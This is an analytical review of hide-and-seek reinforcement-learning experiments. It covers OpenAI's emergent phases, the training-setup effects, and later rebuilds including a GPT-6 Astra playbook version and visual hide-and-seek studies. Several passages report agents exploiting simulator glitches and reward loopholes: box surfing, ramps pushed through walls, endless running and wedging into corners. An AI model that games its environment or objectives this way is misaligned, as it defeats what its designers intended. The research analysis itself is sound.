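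The plotted run also ended too early to show where the balance would settle. By Quanta Magazine's count, it continued for 42 million episodes after the hiders discovered surf defence. TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) places the discovery at 480 million episodes, which leaves 20 million. Surfing took about 270 million episodes to appear after the ramp defence. With another 100 million episodes, the hiders might have become much faster at locking boxes, or the seekers might have continued to gain.

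The hiders may also have had an easier defence. A surfing seeker needs a ramp to get onto a box, and in some episodes the hiders took the ramps into the fort with them instead of locking them at the edge of the play area. A seeker outside the fort then has no ramp to climb, however many boxes are free. The hiders have to move only two ramps instead of securing nine boxes, but they must drag the ramps all the way to the fort and build it large enough to hold them. If they can do that in 96 steps, their decline at the end of the run was due more to the habits they had learned than to the rules.

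### How the set-up decided where training stopped

OpenAI's six phases came from one configuration, and Baker and colleagues also report what happened when they changed it. Some changes affected how the agents learned but left the rules the same. These changes can't alter which team would win under perfect play, so any difference in the outcome must come from which strategies the agents found.

The critic normally receives the complete state of the arena. When the researchers restricted it to what its own agent could observe, training never got past the stage where seekers use ramps to climb into the forts, and the hiders never learned to defend against this.

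It makes sense that ramp defence would get worse with a restricted critic. As with building forts, only the critic's estimate can reinforce dragging a ramp away during preparation. A critic with the full state can use the fact that a seeker is near a ramp or that the ramp is now far from the fort. A restricted critic often lacks this information because the hider is facing another way or a wall blocks its view, which makes the connection between moving a ramp and staying hidden two hundred steps later much harder to learn.

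The size of the training batches had a similar effect. Agents that learned from 16,000 or 8,000 samples per update did not reach ramp defence within the episodes OpenAI allowed. The paper makes the stronger claim that these runs never converged, but they might have reached ramp defence with more training.

A possible reason is that small batches contain too few examples of rare successes. Each sample is a sequence of ten consecutive steps, so the default batch of 64,000 contains 640,000 steps, or about 2,700 episodes of play by one agent. A batch of 8,000 contains about 330 episodes' worth. If an untrained seeker got over a wall with a ramp once in every 500 episodes, a large batch would contain about five successes on average and almost always at least one, while about half of the small batches would contain none. Updates on those batches would not encourage the seeker to go near a ramp,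 and might even discourage it if carrying a ramp slows the seeker down while it chases.

Even with identical rules, which side is ahead depends as much on the amount of training as on the game. In the default set-up, the hiders are ahead if training stops after 300 million episodes, and the seekers if it stops after 400 million. With the restricted critic, the experiment ends with the seekers ahead in discoveries.

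Randomisation works differently because it changes the game itself. Baker and colleagues trained agents in arenas with different amounts of variation between episodes, and six, four or only two phases emerged, depending on the version. If the phases appeared in their usual order, each of these runs ended with the hiders discovering surf defence, ramp defence or forts. This fits the timings, in which the hiders soon answer each new seeker strategy, while the seekers take longer to answer the hiders and sometimes never do.

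In a simpler arena that the researchers also used, the limited supply of objects can end the sequence. The lecture slides *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (Leroy, 2020) describe a fixed room with one or two doors, two boxes inside it, and one ramp that nobody can lock. Two hiders play against two seekers, who start outside the room. The hiders can block the doors with the boxes, but because they can't lock the ramp, they can keep it from the seekers only by taking it inside. The seekers then have no ramp and no free box, so they can't surf. In the larger arena, surfing depends on the hiders failing to secure everything.

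Arenas need to be varied, and they also need to come up at the right time in training. Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) trained a second agent, which they call a teacher, to choose the set-ups in which hide-and-seek agents practise. The teacher is rewarded according to proxies for how much there is to learn, because rewarding it when the students win would be meaningless with two opposing teams. The most consistent proxy was value disagreement, the extent to which several estimates of the students' future reward differ, and it sped up learning. If the estimates agree on a set-up, the students have probably already mastered it or have no chance in it.

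### The endless plane

The clearest case of the rules deciding the winner comes from an early build of the game in which the ground extended forever. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards, away from the seekers, holding the wall in front of them to block the view. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include this case among the 26 accounts of unexpected AI behavior in *AI Finds A Way*, and write that the hiders would always win this way.

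A short calculation shows why the seekers could do so little. The hiders run for 96 steps before the seekers move and for another 144 afterwards, so they cover 240 steps' worth of ground in total, against 144 for the seekers. If both teams start from the same place, a hider stays ahead until the end of the episode as long as

240 × (hider's speed) > 144 × (seeker's speed),

which means that it needs to run at only 60% of the seeker's speed. Even a hider slowed down considerably by the wall would get away. With perfect play on both sides the hiders would be out of sight all the time, for a total of +144, and no amount of training would help the seekers.

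The designers responded by adding walls around the arena and a penalty of −10 for any agent that goes outside a square 18 metres across. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider who is out of sight outside the square receives 1 − 10 = −9 per step, while a hider in full view inside it receives −1, so running away is much worse than being seen. A single deduction of 10 points per episode would not have been enough to deter hiders from running away, since a hider could gain up to 288 points by going from always seen to never seen.

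It is unclear how often the agents found this trick. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported in its account of OpenAI's findings that without the penalty the hiders learned to run off with a box "in rare cases". This and the description by Dharna and colleagues can both be correct if the strategy always worked but the agents discovered it in few training runs, or if the two refer to different versions of the arena. Dharna and colleagues base their account on OpenAI's announcement and on Jeff Clune, one of their co-authors, whom OpenAI thanks for feedback on the original work. The word "always" thus comes from someone close to the project, not from a published measurement.

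Both teams found other loopholes. Hiders could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, and the simulator would let it pass through the wall and out of the play area. This is a stronger defence than locking the ramp, because a seeker can still use a locked ramp to get onto a box. Seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

The final balance partly reflects which exploits the designers chose to remove. They blocked endless running, which would have given the hiders a permanent win, but left in surfing, the seekers' only known way around the ramp defence, which became the fifth phase. If they had prevented agents from grabbing a box they were standing on, the game would probably have stopped at four phases, with the hiders keeping their advantage from about 110 million episodes onwards. Both decisions are defensible, since endless running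 stops the game from developing and surfing carries it further.

### Food, guards and larger games

Baker and colleagues also tested a variant in which hiders can earn extra reward by eating food. According to Leroy, a hider gets this reward only when the preparation phase is over, the hider is close to the food and can see it, and no seeker is looking at the hiders. This gives hiders a reason to build their forts around the food instead of wherever is most convenient. Agents in this variant went through four levels of skill.

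A harder variant has only one piece of food at a time. When a hider eats it, the food reappears at a random spot within a square in the middle of the arena. A small shelter around the current piece is soon useless, so the hiders need a fort that encloses the whole square. Leroy reports that the results depended strongly on the size of that square.

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | Share of the arena's floor | What the hiders learned |
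|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 2.8% | Large forts, after 15 billion samples |
| One fifth | 4% | Large forts, after 45 billion samples |
| One quarter | 6.25% | To ignore the food and protect themselves |

Increasing the square's side from a sixth to a fifth of the arena's tripled the training the hiders needed. At a quarter, they gave up on the food. A fort of that size may be impossible to build in the time available, or possible but too hard to discover. Either way, the designers changed the hiders' strategy by adjusting a single number while keeping the agents, objects and training method the same.

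In the food-protection game, where the hiders have to guard food, they learned to trap the seekers instead of enclosing themselves or the food. A seeker shut in behind boxes can't chase anyone or fetch a ramp. The standard rules also make trapping possible, since the seekers can't move during preparation or unlock the hiders' boxes. But trapping is harder when several seekers start far apart, because each may need its own enclosure. This could explain why trapping is not among the six phases of the standard game.

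The researchers ran further tests with more hiders, more ramps or more boxes. An extra box gives the hiders building material, but once the seekers can surf, it is also one more object to lock. An extra ramp mostly helps the seekers, because the hiders have to remove it before they can rely on their walls. An extra hider can share the work but also gives the seekers another target, and the whole team loses a point whenever any hider is visible. If the hiders' main problem is time, more boxes should hurt small teams most, and extra hiders should help as long as they all fit in one shelter.

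### Would there have been a seventh phase?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the range of strategies in their environment is "inherently bounded" and probably won't go beyond the six phases they found. They present the game as a proof of concept, and the physics simulator makes it easy to extend.

The limits of the game are a good argument for this view. The arena contains boxes, ramps and walls, and an agent can only move, turn, grab and lock. If the hiders lock every ramp and box before the seekers are released, the seekers have nothing left to carry. Further learning would then mostly make the agents faster or more reliable at the same things, which the researchers would not count as a new phase.

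The researchers had thought ramp defence would be the last strategy to emerge, until the seekers began to surf. The ramp loopholes show that the simulator had other oddities, some of which could be turned into complete strategies. The hiders might also have done better than their final strategy, for example by trapping the seekers or keeping both ramps inside. This amount of training produced six phases, but more could well be possible.

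The argument for a limit also does not show who would win there. In an arena with three hiders and three boxes, perfect hiders could probably secure everything and keep the seekers out. With one hider, three seekers and nine boxes, even a perfect hider might run out of time. The value of the game as OpenAI defined it is an average over all such arenas. A designer could shift it toward the hiders by extending the preparation phase to half of the episode or removing two boxes, and toward the seekers by starting them closer to the ramps.

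### What nobody measured

Baker and colleagues did not publish results for hiders and seekers from different phases playing each other. We know how each version of the hiders did against the seekers of its own time, but not how the final hiders would do against the seekers from the ramp phase. They might win easily, or they might have become so focused on locking boxes that they no longer dealt with ramps properly, in which case a seeker strategy from 100 million episodes would work again. The counts of locked objects show that the hiders locked more boxes as training went on, but not whether they could beat earlier seekers.

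The training may have included some protection against such forgetting. Leroy's slides mention a 5% chance that an agent would use an earlier version of the policy, to make the agents more robust. If each agent in a two-against-two game had this chance independently, about 19% of episodes would include at least one older policy. Agents would then encounter old strategies now and then, though any particular one would quickly become rarer as old versions accumulated. A cross-play table would show whether this was enough to prevent forgetting.

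The curves also rest on only three training runs. The phases are striking enough that three runs are decent evidence they are not an accident, but three runs are weaker evidence about which team is ahead at the end. Even if each run were equally likely to end with either team in front, all three would agree a quarter of the time. The average can also shift noticeably if the seekers in one run learn to surf 50 million episodes before those in the others, because it then combines seekers who surf with seekers who don't.

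The researchers also did not measure how exploitable the final policies were. They could have trained new seekers only to beat the final hiders, and new hiders only to beat the final seekers. The results would have put rough limits on the value of the game, which the reward curve cannot do however long the training lasts.

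## Later rebuilds of the same game

Baker and colleagues trained their agents on a system that OpenAI has not released. If the six phases depended on its details, other teams should find different strategies or a different order. Four groups have rebuilt the game, in arenas ranging from a close copy of OpenAI's to a building where the agents fly. Hiders learned to build shelters in all four, but no group reports box surfing.

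### The first four phases again

The closest copy comes from Tsinghua University. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source system for reinforcement learning on large computer clusters, and hide-and-seek was the hardest task the team tested it on. They kept OpenAI's arena, network and training settings, and their agents went through the first four phases in the original order.

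Mei and colleagues at Tsinghua timed their runs only up to ramp defence, and they describe the original experiment as having four stages. OpenAI's agents took roughly three times as many episodes to learn box surfing as to learn ramp defence, so the Tsinghua agents probably didn't train long enough to find it.

In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, a second Tsinghua team, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), used a much smaller arena that OpenAI had also built. It is a square with a one-door room in one corner, and it holds two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. An episode lasts 80 steps. Every agent knows where everything is, even behind walls, so the seeker doesn't have to search and only needs to reach a place from which it can see a hider.

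The same four phases appeared. In this arena, the hiders make a fort by locking the box in the room's doorway, and they defend against the ramp by bringing it inside or locking it far from the wall. Surfing was very unlikely to follow, because it requires a free box and the only box is locked in the doorway.

The rules explain much of this order, because each strategy helps only against the one before it. Any learner that adapts only to the opponents it meets will therefore discover forts, ramps and ramp defence in that order, whatever algorithm it uses. Surfing depended on a quirk of the simulator, so it is the discovery that most needs to be reproduced independently.

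The two Tsinghua studies are also not fully independent of the original, because Yi Wu, one of the seven authors of OpenAI's paper, is an author of both.

### Reaching the phases with less training

Mei and colleagues made training faster mainly through engineering. Their system splits the work into three jobs: simulating the arenas, running the network to choose actions, and updating the network. Each job can run on its own pool of machines, whereas most earlier open-source systems tie two of the jobs to the same machine, so one often waits for the other. In the faster of their two set-ups, a processor core waiting for an action in one arena moves on to simulate another.

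This system reached ramp defence up to three times faster than OpenAI had reported when the network ran on ordinary processors, and up to five times faster when it ran on graphics chips. At five times the speed, OpenAI's standard 34-hour run would take about seven hours. The agents also needed fewer steps of play, which Mei and colleagues attribute partly to the trainer receiving more up-to-date data. They compared their times with OpenAI's published figures because they could not run OpenAI's system themselves. None of the other open-source systems they tried could reproduce the result.

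Chen and colleagues instead changed where the games start. In ordinary self-play, every episode begins from the normal starting position, so agents rarely practise situations that come late in a long chain of actions. To illustrate this, they use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player scores only by winning n rounds in a row, and any draw or loss ends the game. With random play, the first player wins each round a third of the time, so it wins ten in a row about once in 3^10 = 59,049 attempts. The players learn nothing from almost all the other attempts.

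If the program saves every situation it reaches and can start new games from there, it takes about three attempts to get from one round to the next, so it reaches the tenth round after about 27. It can then learn the last round first, then the ninth, and so on back to the beginning. Total play grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, instead of 3^n. A seeker that has to fetch a ramp, turn it, push it against a wall and climb it faces a similar chain of steps, and it learns much faster if some episodes begin with the ramp already near the wall.

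The program also needs a way to choose among the saved situations. Ideally it would pick those where the critics' estimates are furthest from the result under perfect play, but nobody knows that result during training. Chen and colleagues therefore use a substitute. One critic estimates the hiders' future reward, and another estimates the seeker's. Since the game is zero-sum, reversing the sign of the seeker's estimate gives a second opinion about the hiders. Each saved situation gets the weight

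weight = α × (average change in the two estimates since the last update)² + variance of the two estimates,

where α is 1 in the hide-and-seek runs. As an invented example, take a situation in which the two estimates for the hiders are now 10 and 4, and were 6 and 2 before the last update. They rose by 4 and 2, an average of 3, so the first term is 9. Their mean is 7 and each is 3 away from it, so the variance is also 9, and the weight is 18. A situation that both critics have valued at 20 since before the last update has a weight of 0, because there is probably nothing left to learn from it.

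An episode starts from a saved situation 70% of the time, and situations with larger weights come up more often. The other 30% start normally, so the agents keep practising the full game. The program mostly chose starts with the hiders inside the room during the fort-building phase, and starts with the seeker close to a wall during the ramp phase. The agents reached the end of the fourth phase with about half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed.

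The variance term is similar to the value disagreement that Kanitscheider and Edwards used for their teacher. Chen and colleagues tested the two terms separately in another game, a predator-prey chase, and found that they worked better together.

The method shortens each phase but keeps the sequence; the agents do not skip straight to the best strategies. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the estimated reward in hide-and-seek rises and falls as each side finds something new, so a rapidly changing estimate shows only that the agents are on their way to the next turning point. The method also does not tell the agents what to discover, since every saved situation comes from their own play.

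### Strategies on a schedule

A third group, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), gave its agents much more guidance. Their paper, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, rebuilt the game in the Unity engine with agents that fly like drones. Because these agents don't need ramps to get over walls, the group replaced the ramps with windows and doorways and supplied one movable prop for each opening.

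The hiders trained on four levels of increasing difficulty, moving up when their reward passed a threshold. They also earned a reward for each door or window they closed. An episode ended early when a team succeeded at the next strategy, for example when hiders that had only been running away managed to build a fort.

These choices make it difficult to call the shelters emergent. The designers had already decided that closing doors was the next step, rewarded the agents directly for it, and programmed the environment to check for it. The result shows that a suitable reward and a gradual curriculum can teach flying agents to block openings, but not that competition alone would have led them to do so.

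Kamal and colleagues tested what happens without the levels. After 3.3 million steps, the hiders had learned only to run away. This is expected in a very short test, because OpenAI's agents played about 25 million episodes of 240 steps, or 6 billion steps, before they built forts.

The same confusion of units affects the study's claim about speed. Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million at OpenAI, and conclude that their method is faster by 22.7 million steps. But OpenAI's figure counts episodes. In steps, Kamal's agents needed about 2,600 times fewer than OpenAI's. This larger gap mostly reflects how much easier the designers had made the task.

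The agents did find some exploits that nobody had planned. Seekers moving at high speed sometimes passed through walls, and hiders wedged themselves into corners of the boundary to reduce the penalty for colliding with a seeker. These glitches are the closest thing to box surfing in the four rebuilds. Kamal and colleagues recommend designing such exploits out of the environment to save training time.

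### A pretrained model that keeps notes

The most recent rebuild uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for both roles instead of starting from random parameters. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026), a technical report from the developer MirroS, describes the setup. A physics engine keeps track of the objects, and a second model turns the geometry of the scene into realistic first-person pictures. The players see only these pictures, with no coordinates, and write short Python programs to move around or handle objects.

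The game is also simpler than OpenAI's. One hider plays against one seeker. The hider arranges the scene and then hands control to the seeker, so it can win only through its preparation.

The model's parameters stay fixed between games, but each role has a playbook of short text files, each containing one lesson. The playbook starts empty. After every round of five games, each role reviews its own programs and the pictures it saw, works out what went wrong and adds new files. Players in the next round read the accumulated files before they begin.

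Hiders used movable panels to build a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). In one game, a seeker's first leap from the ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Chi and colleagues compare these numbers with OpenAI's 25 million and 100 million episodes, and their summary contrasts four rounds with millions. They later warn, rightly, that the figures don't give a direct ratio of sample efficiency. OpenAI's agents began unable to walk in a straight line, whereas GPT-6 Astra started with knowledge of what ramps and walls are for and only had to carry out a plan from pictures. Its training data probably also included accounts of the 2019 experiment, since many articles describe the strategies in detail. If so, its use of shelters and ramps may come partly from those accounts.

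The two sets of numbers also measure different things. OpenAI's episode counts, averaged over three runs, mark when a strategy became common across a huge number of games. The rounds in *AgentGarten* come from one recorded run, and Chi and colleagues do not report how many of the five games in a round included a shelter or a ramp. A strategy that succeeds once in fifty games would not have shown up in OpenAI's statistics.

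It is also unclear how much the notes contributed. Chi and colleagues report no comparison in which the same model played without a playbook, so the ramp crossing in round 10 could be partly due to a favourable layout. Single games can also be too noisy to show whether the notes help. In another of their tasks, which involved a wheel loader in a quarry, the model played one game per round and scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100.

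The reported sequence ends with seekers using ramps. Chi and colleagues describe no hider that removed or locked a ramp, as hiders did next in OpenAI's game and in both Tsinghua studies. The rules may have prevented this response, which a model that understands ramps would otherwise probably find quickly, perhaps in the next round. Their appendix contains the players' instructions for four other tasks but not for hide-and-seek, so it isn't known how long the hider had to prepare or whether it could lock objects.

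### Who was ahead

Of the four groups, only Chen and colleagues give the average reward in each phase. They score each step +1 or −1, as OpenAI does, but do not give the length of the preparation phase. If it takes 40% of the episode, as in OpenAI's game, 48 of the 80 steps are scored, and an average hider reward of R means the seeker sees a hider on (48 − R)/2 of those steps.

| Phase | Hiders' average reward | Steps in view, out of 48 | Share of time hidden |
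|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | about −20 | 34 | 29% |
| Fort building | about 30 | 9 | 81% |
| Ramp use | about 25 | 11.5 | 76% |
| Ramp defence | about 40 | 4 | 92% |

The seeker is ahead only while both sides are just running around. Once the hiders can block the door, they stay ahead for the rest of training, even after the seeker learns to climb. With the ramp, the seeker sees the hiders for only about two and a half more steps per episode, perhaps because it spends most of its 48 steps fetching the ramp and pushing it to the wall.

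The room suits the hiders very well because they have only one box and one ramp to secure, so each hider can deal with one object. Their lasting lead fits Baker and colleagues' suggestion that small teams run out of time in OpenAI's larger arenas, but doesn't confirm it, because the arenas also differ in size, episode length and what the agents can see.

The objects' starting positions also matter, but Chen and colleagues describe them inconsistently. In the main text, the box and the ramp can start anywhere in the arena, but in the appendix both start inside the room with the hiders. The appendix version can't be quite right, because hiders who blocked the door would always shut the ramp in with them, and the seeker could never have learned to use it.

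Chen and colleagues treat a reward of 40 as the end of learning. They describe hide-and-seek as a game with a known Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a two-sided zero-sum game, the result at such an equilibrium is called the value of the game. A value of 40 is plausible for an arena this simple, where a locked door and a locked ramp leave the seeker with no obvious way in. But they offer no proof, and they didn't train a new seeker against the final hiders. If such a seeker found a way in, the value would be lower than 40.

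They did run this kind of test in their other games, the predator-prey chase, in which three slow predators pursue one faster prey, and three situations from simulated football. Their method produced the least exploitable policies in these games. To draw a single curve of exploitability over time, they took nine saved versions from each of three training runs and trained a new opponent against each version for 200 million samples. This took 5.4 billion samples in total, 45 times as many as the three training runs themselves, which used 40 million each. That helps to explain why nobody has measured exploitability for the full hide-and-seek game.

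Mei and colleagues made the full game harder to see how far their system could go. They doubled the size of the play area but kept the episode the same length. If the floor area doubled, the average trip to fetch a box or ramp became about 41% longer (a factor of √2). This hurts the hiders, who have no extra time to prepare, but it also helps them because the seekers have further to go afterwards. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

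The hiders still learned to lock the ramps, but took almost twice as long on the same computers. Doubling the number of computers halved the time in the version that used ordinary processors, which then ran on more than 15,000 cores. It made little difference in the version that used graphics chips.

Mei and colleagues tracked progress in the larger arena by counting how many ramps the hiders had locked by the end of preparation. A high count is a good sign that the fourth phase has arrived but a poor measure of who is winning. Hiders that spent all their preparation time locking two distant ramps would get a perfect count but have no shelter.

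In the Unity version, the hiders seem to have won. The seekers first trained for 5.3 million steps against hiders that ran, and then faced hiders that had learned to close openings. The seekers' reward fell steeply because they could no longer see anyone. Seekers have no tool that reopens a blocked window, so a hider team that closes every opening in time can't lose except through a glitch. The hiders' reward is a less informative measure because they receive a bonus for each opening they close, with no matching loss for the seekers. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, and a high reward for the hiders doesn't imply a bad result for the seekers.

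Chi and colleagues report no win rates for hide-and-seek, although they give a score for every round of the four other tasks. Win rates would be unusually easy to measure in their set-up, because a playbook is a set of text files and anyone can save both roles' notes after each round. With ten rounds and five games per pairing, playing every round's hiders against every round's seekers would take 500 games.

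## Hiding and seeking by sight: Visual Hide and Seek and the Cache game

The agents in OpenAI's game and in the Tsinghua rebuilds received the positions of objects as a list. In two studies from 2019, the agents saw only images, so they had to learn to recognise walls and opponents as well as how to respond to them. In Visual Hide and Seek, a seeker chases a hider, and only the hider learns. In the Cache game, both sides learn, and the hider conceals an object instead of itself. By 2026 a pretrained model could play from pictures without further training, as in *AgentGarten*.

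### A learning hider and a programmed seeker

In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), Chen, Song and colleagues at Columbia University trained a hider in a square arena of 14 by 14 units with obstacles. The seeker catches the hider by touching it, so the hider can stay in full view without penalty as long as it keeps its distance. In OpenAI's game, hiders lose a point at every step they are seen.

The hider receives a first-person image that covers 120 degrees and can move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stand still. It moves at 2 units per second and the seeker at 1.5. The hider could run away forever on unbounded ground, but here it reaches a wall after at most seven seconds of running parallel to a side and then has to get past the seeker. Both agents start at random positions, facing each other even if an obstacle stands between them.

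The seeker follows three rules that don't change during training. If it sees the hider, it moves towards it. If it loses sight of the hider, it goes to where it last saw it. If the hider isn't there, it visits a set of points around the arena in a fixed order until it sees the hider again.

The hider earns 0.001 for every step it survives and loses 1 if the seeker catches it. A game lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a hider that survives to the end scores +1, and one caught at step 400 scores 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The researchers trained each hider for 8 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that OpenAI also used. OpenAI's agents needed about 4,000 times as many steps to reach ramp defence.

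### Seven hiders

To find out what shapes a hider's strategy, the researchers trained seven hiders from scratch under different conditions. They changed three things:

- Speed: One hider moved at only 1 unit per second, and two others could accelerate beyond the usual 2.
- Visibility: Two hiders, one of them also able to accelerate, earned an extra 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in its sight.
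- Predictability: In one variant, the seeker went to random places instead of following its route, and headed for the hider once it came into view. Another variant combined this seeker with a random number of obstacles in random positions.

The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it. If a share p of games reach the end and each of these counts as 1,000 steps, the lost games last an average of (A − 1,000p)/(1 − p) steps, where A is the average length of all games.

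| Hider | Average steps survived | Games survived to the end | Average length of lost games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to accelerate | 526 | 34% | 282 |
| Basic version | 500 | 45% | 85 |
| Able to accelerate, with visibility reward | 406 | 33% | 114 |
| Unpredictable seeker and random obstacles | 291 | 18% | 140 |
| Unpredictable seeker | 277 | 23% | 65 |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 19% | 62 |
| Slower | 73 | 1% | 63 |

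Hiders with random parameters lasted between 35 and 48 steps and never survived a game, so all seven trained hiders learned something. The slower hider learned the least, surviving one game and usually lasting only slightly longer than an untrained one.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Chen, Song and colleagues describe a test of 100 games per hider, but every rate they report matches a whole number of games out of 97 (44 for the basic hider, 33 for the one that could accelerate). With so few games, a rate near 45% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The hider that could accelerate survived fewer complete games than the basic one, but it may be no worse, and there is no good evidence that it is better. The researchers conclude that stronger hiders perform better, but the results clearly show only that the slow hider did worse than the rest.

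When the basic hider loses, it tends to lose early, after about 85 of 1,000 steps. If it survives the opening, it can probably settle into a routine that the programmed seeker never breaks. The results against the unpredictable seeker support this explanation. That seeker should be easier to escape because it doesn't go to where it last saw the hider, yet the share of games survived fell from 45% to 23%. Much of the basic hider's success may have come from learning the habits of one particular opponent.

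The visibility reward had a more surprising effect. It was supposed to help, and the rules of capture stayed the same, but the share of games survived dropped from 45% to 19%. One possible reason is that the new reward can favour a hider that hides well and loses over one that runs in the open and survives. With the extra reward, each hidden step is worth 0.002 and each visible step is worth nothing. A hider that spends the whole game in view and escapes therefore finishes with 0, while one that stays hidden for 600 steps before the seeker catches it finishes with 1.2 − 1 = +0.2. Part of the drop may come from the hider learning a different goal, and part from learning less well.

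### What the seeker can see

A good hider should be able to tell whether the seeker can see it. Chen, Song and colleagues looked for this information inside the trained networks with a method called probing. They recorded the numbers a middle layer produced for each image, then trained a simple classifier to answer a yes-or-no question from those numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers contain the answer.

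The researchers asked whether the seeker is visible to the hider and whether the hider is visible to the seeker. The second question is harder because the hider's image may not contain the answer. For example, a seeker standing behind the hider can see it without appearing in that image.

| Hider | Is the seeker in view? (trained / random network) | Can the seeker see the hider? (trained / random network) | Gain on the second question, in points |
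|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable seeker | 96% / 78% | 95% / 65% | 30 |
| Visibility reward | 96% / 78% | 95% / 66% | 29 |
| Unpredictable seeker and random obstacles | 96% / 79% | 95% / 71% | 24 |
| Able to accelerate | 90% / 73% | 78% / 60% | 18 |
| Slower | 84% / 78% | 81% / 69% | 12 |
| Basic version | 91% / 77% | 75% / 64% | 11 |
| Able to accelerate, with visibility reward | 78% / 72% | 63% / 60% | 3 |

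A classifier using the output of a random network already answers the second question with 60% to 71% accuracy. That output retains much of the original image, and the classifier also benefits if one answer is more common than the other. The gain from training is therefore more informative than the raw accuracy.

The researchers state that they did not use the correct answers during training. This isn't quite right for the two hiders with the visibility reward, because that reward depends on whether the seeker can see the hider, which is the answer to the second question. The best evidence comes from the hider that faced the unpredictable seeker. It was rewarded only for surviving, not for staying out of sight, yet its network came to represent the hider's visibility with 95% accuracy.

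A probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the hider acts on it. To examine behaviour, the researchers followed each hider for 50,000 steps and recorded how often it could see the seeker, how often the seeker could see it, and how often it could see an obstacle.

The basic hider mostly turned its back on the seeker and ran, in full view. The slower hider, which couldn't outrun the seeker, spent more time near an obstacle where neither agent could see the other. The hider that could accelerate walked towards the seeker while facing it, then retreated when the seeker came too close, so the distance between them rose and fell repeatedly. With the visibility reward added, the fast hider followed the seeker from behind and watched it from outside its field of view.

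This last strategy seems to require a good sense of what the seeker can see, but the hider that learned it did worst on the probes. Either the network stores the information in a form that the simple classifier can't detect, or the hider learned a routine that keeps it behind the seeker without representing its own visibility. Probing alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Why a handicap might help

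Chen, Song and colleagues plotted accuracy on the second question against survival time and fitted a parabola that peaks at intermediate survival times, so the hiders that survived longest did not have the most informative networks. They conclude that a moderate weakness makes a hider learn more about its surroundings, while too much weakness prevents it from learning.

The reasoning is plausible. A fast hider can wait until the seeker is close and then run, so it has to notice little more than when the seeker fills its view. A hider that can't escape this way has to use obstacles, which only works if it can tell which positions are out of sight. At the other extreme, a hider that loses almost every game within 60 or 70 steps has few examples of successful hiding to learn from.

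The evidence for this is weaker than the curve suggests, because the curve passes through only seven points, each from one trained policy. The three hiders with 95% accuracy all survived for 236 to 291 steps on average, but only two of them faced something that made the game harder. The third had the visibility reward, which was meant to help. Training raised the accuracy of the slower hider, the only one with a plain physical handicap, by 12 percentage points on the second question, about the same as for the basic hider, and by only 5 on the first, the smallest gain of the seven. Among the three hiders that survived longest, accuracy rises with survival, from 63% to 75% to 78%, while the parabola falls.

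The three best hiders may all have had a reason to keep watching the seeker. A hider can learn a predictable seeker's route, but it has to look out for one that moves at random. The visibility reward has a similar effect, since it makes the seeker's line of sight matter at every step. The researchers also suggest that these hiders may do better on the second question because they had to pay attention to the seeker more often. If so, the need to watch the seeker helped them, rather than a handicap as such, and making a hider slower would not reliably teach it more.

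Either way, hiders that survived more often had not necessarily learned better. A hider that survives 23% of its games may have a better model of its opponent than one that survives 45%. Similarly, OpenAI's agents kept getting better at hide-and-seek without getting better at building tasks.

### What one learner can show about the balance

The seeker caught the hider in more than half of the games in all seven variants, but this doesn't mean the rules favour the seeker.

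Training a hider against a programmed seeker is half of an exploitability test. The best possible hider would survive at least as often against that seeker as it would if both sides played perfectly (the value of the game), since a fixed set of rules can't do better than perfect play. But the trained hider is not the best possible one, so its 45% could be above or below that value. A seeker that learned to cut off the hider's escape routes might lower the figure a lot, and a better hider could raise it.

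The researchers attribute many of the hider's losses to its network's lack of memory. Each action depends only on the current image, so once the seeker leaves the hider's view, the network has no record of where the seeker was. The seeker, which is programmed rather than trained, does remember where it last saw the hider.

It is also unclear whether the basic hider is faster than the seeker. The description of the game gives the hider a speed of 2 units per second and the seeker 1.5, but the researchers treat the two as equally fast when they discuss the results. Surviving 45% of the games would be a better performance at equal speeds than if the hider were a third faster.

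Some comparisons between the variants are still useful. The slower hider's drop from 45% to 1% is expected, since a seeker moving at 1.5 catches a hider moving at 1 in any straight chase. The visibility reward changes only what the hider learns to do, so the drop to 19% doesn't show whom the rules of capture favour. The variant with an unpredictable seeker changes the hider's opponent.

The team said on a poster, also titled *Visual Hide and Seek*, that it planned to move the game to physical robots. This would require more efficient learning algorithms, because a robot can't practise for 8 million steps as easily as a simulated agent.

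### Hiding an object in a room

In the second study, *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019), Weihs and colleagues trained both sides of a game called Cache, in which one agent hides an object in a realistic simulated room and another tries to find it. They mainly wanted to know what the agents learn about the world by playing. They found that the agents' networks came to represent, among other things, free space, containment (one thing being inside another) and object permanence (objects continuing to exist when out of sight).

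A game of Cache has five stages. The hider first explores and maps the room. In the second stage, perspective simulation, it considers the room from other viewpoints, because a spot that looks hidden from one side may be in plain view from another. It then places the object, and can manipulate it afterward. Finally, the seeker searches for the object.

The seeker is rewarded for finding the object, and the hider for making it hard to find. The object can't run away once the search has begun, so speed and escape don't matter. The hider has to win through its preparation, as in *AgentGarten*, and can't correct a poor choice when the seeker comes near.

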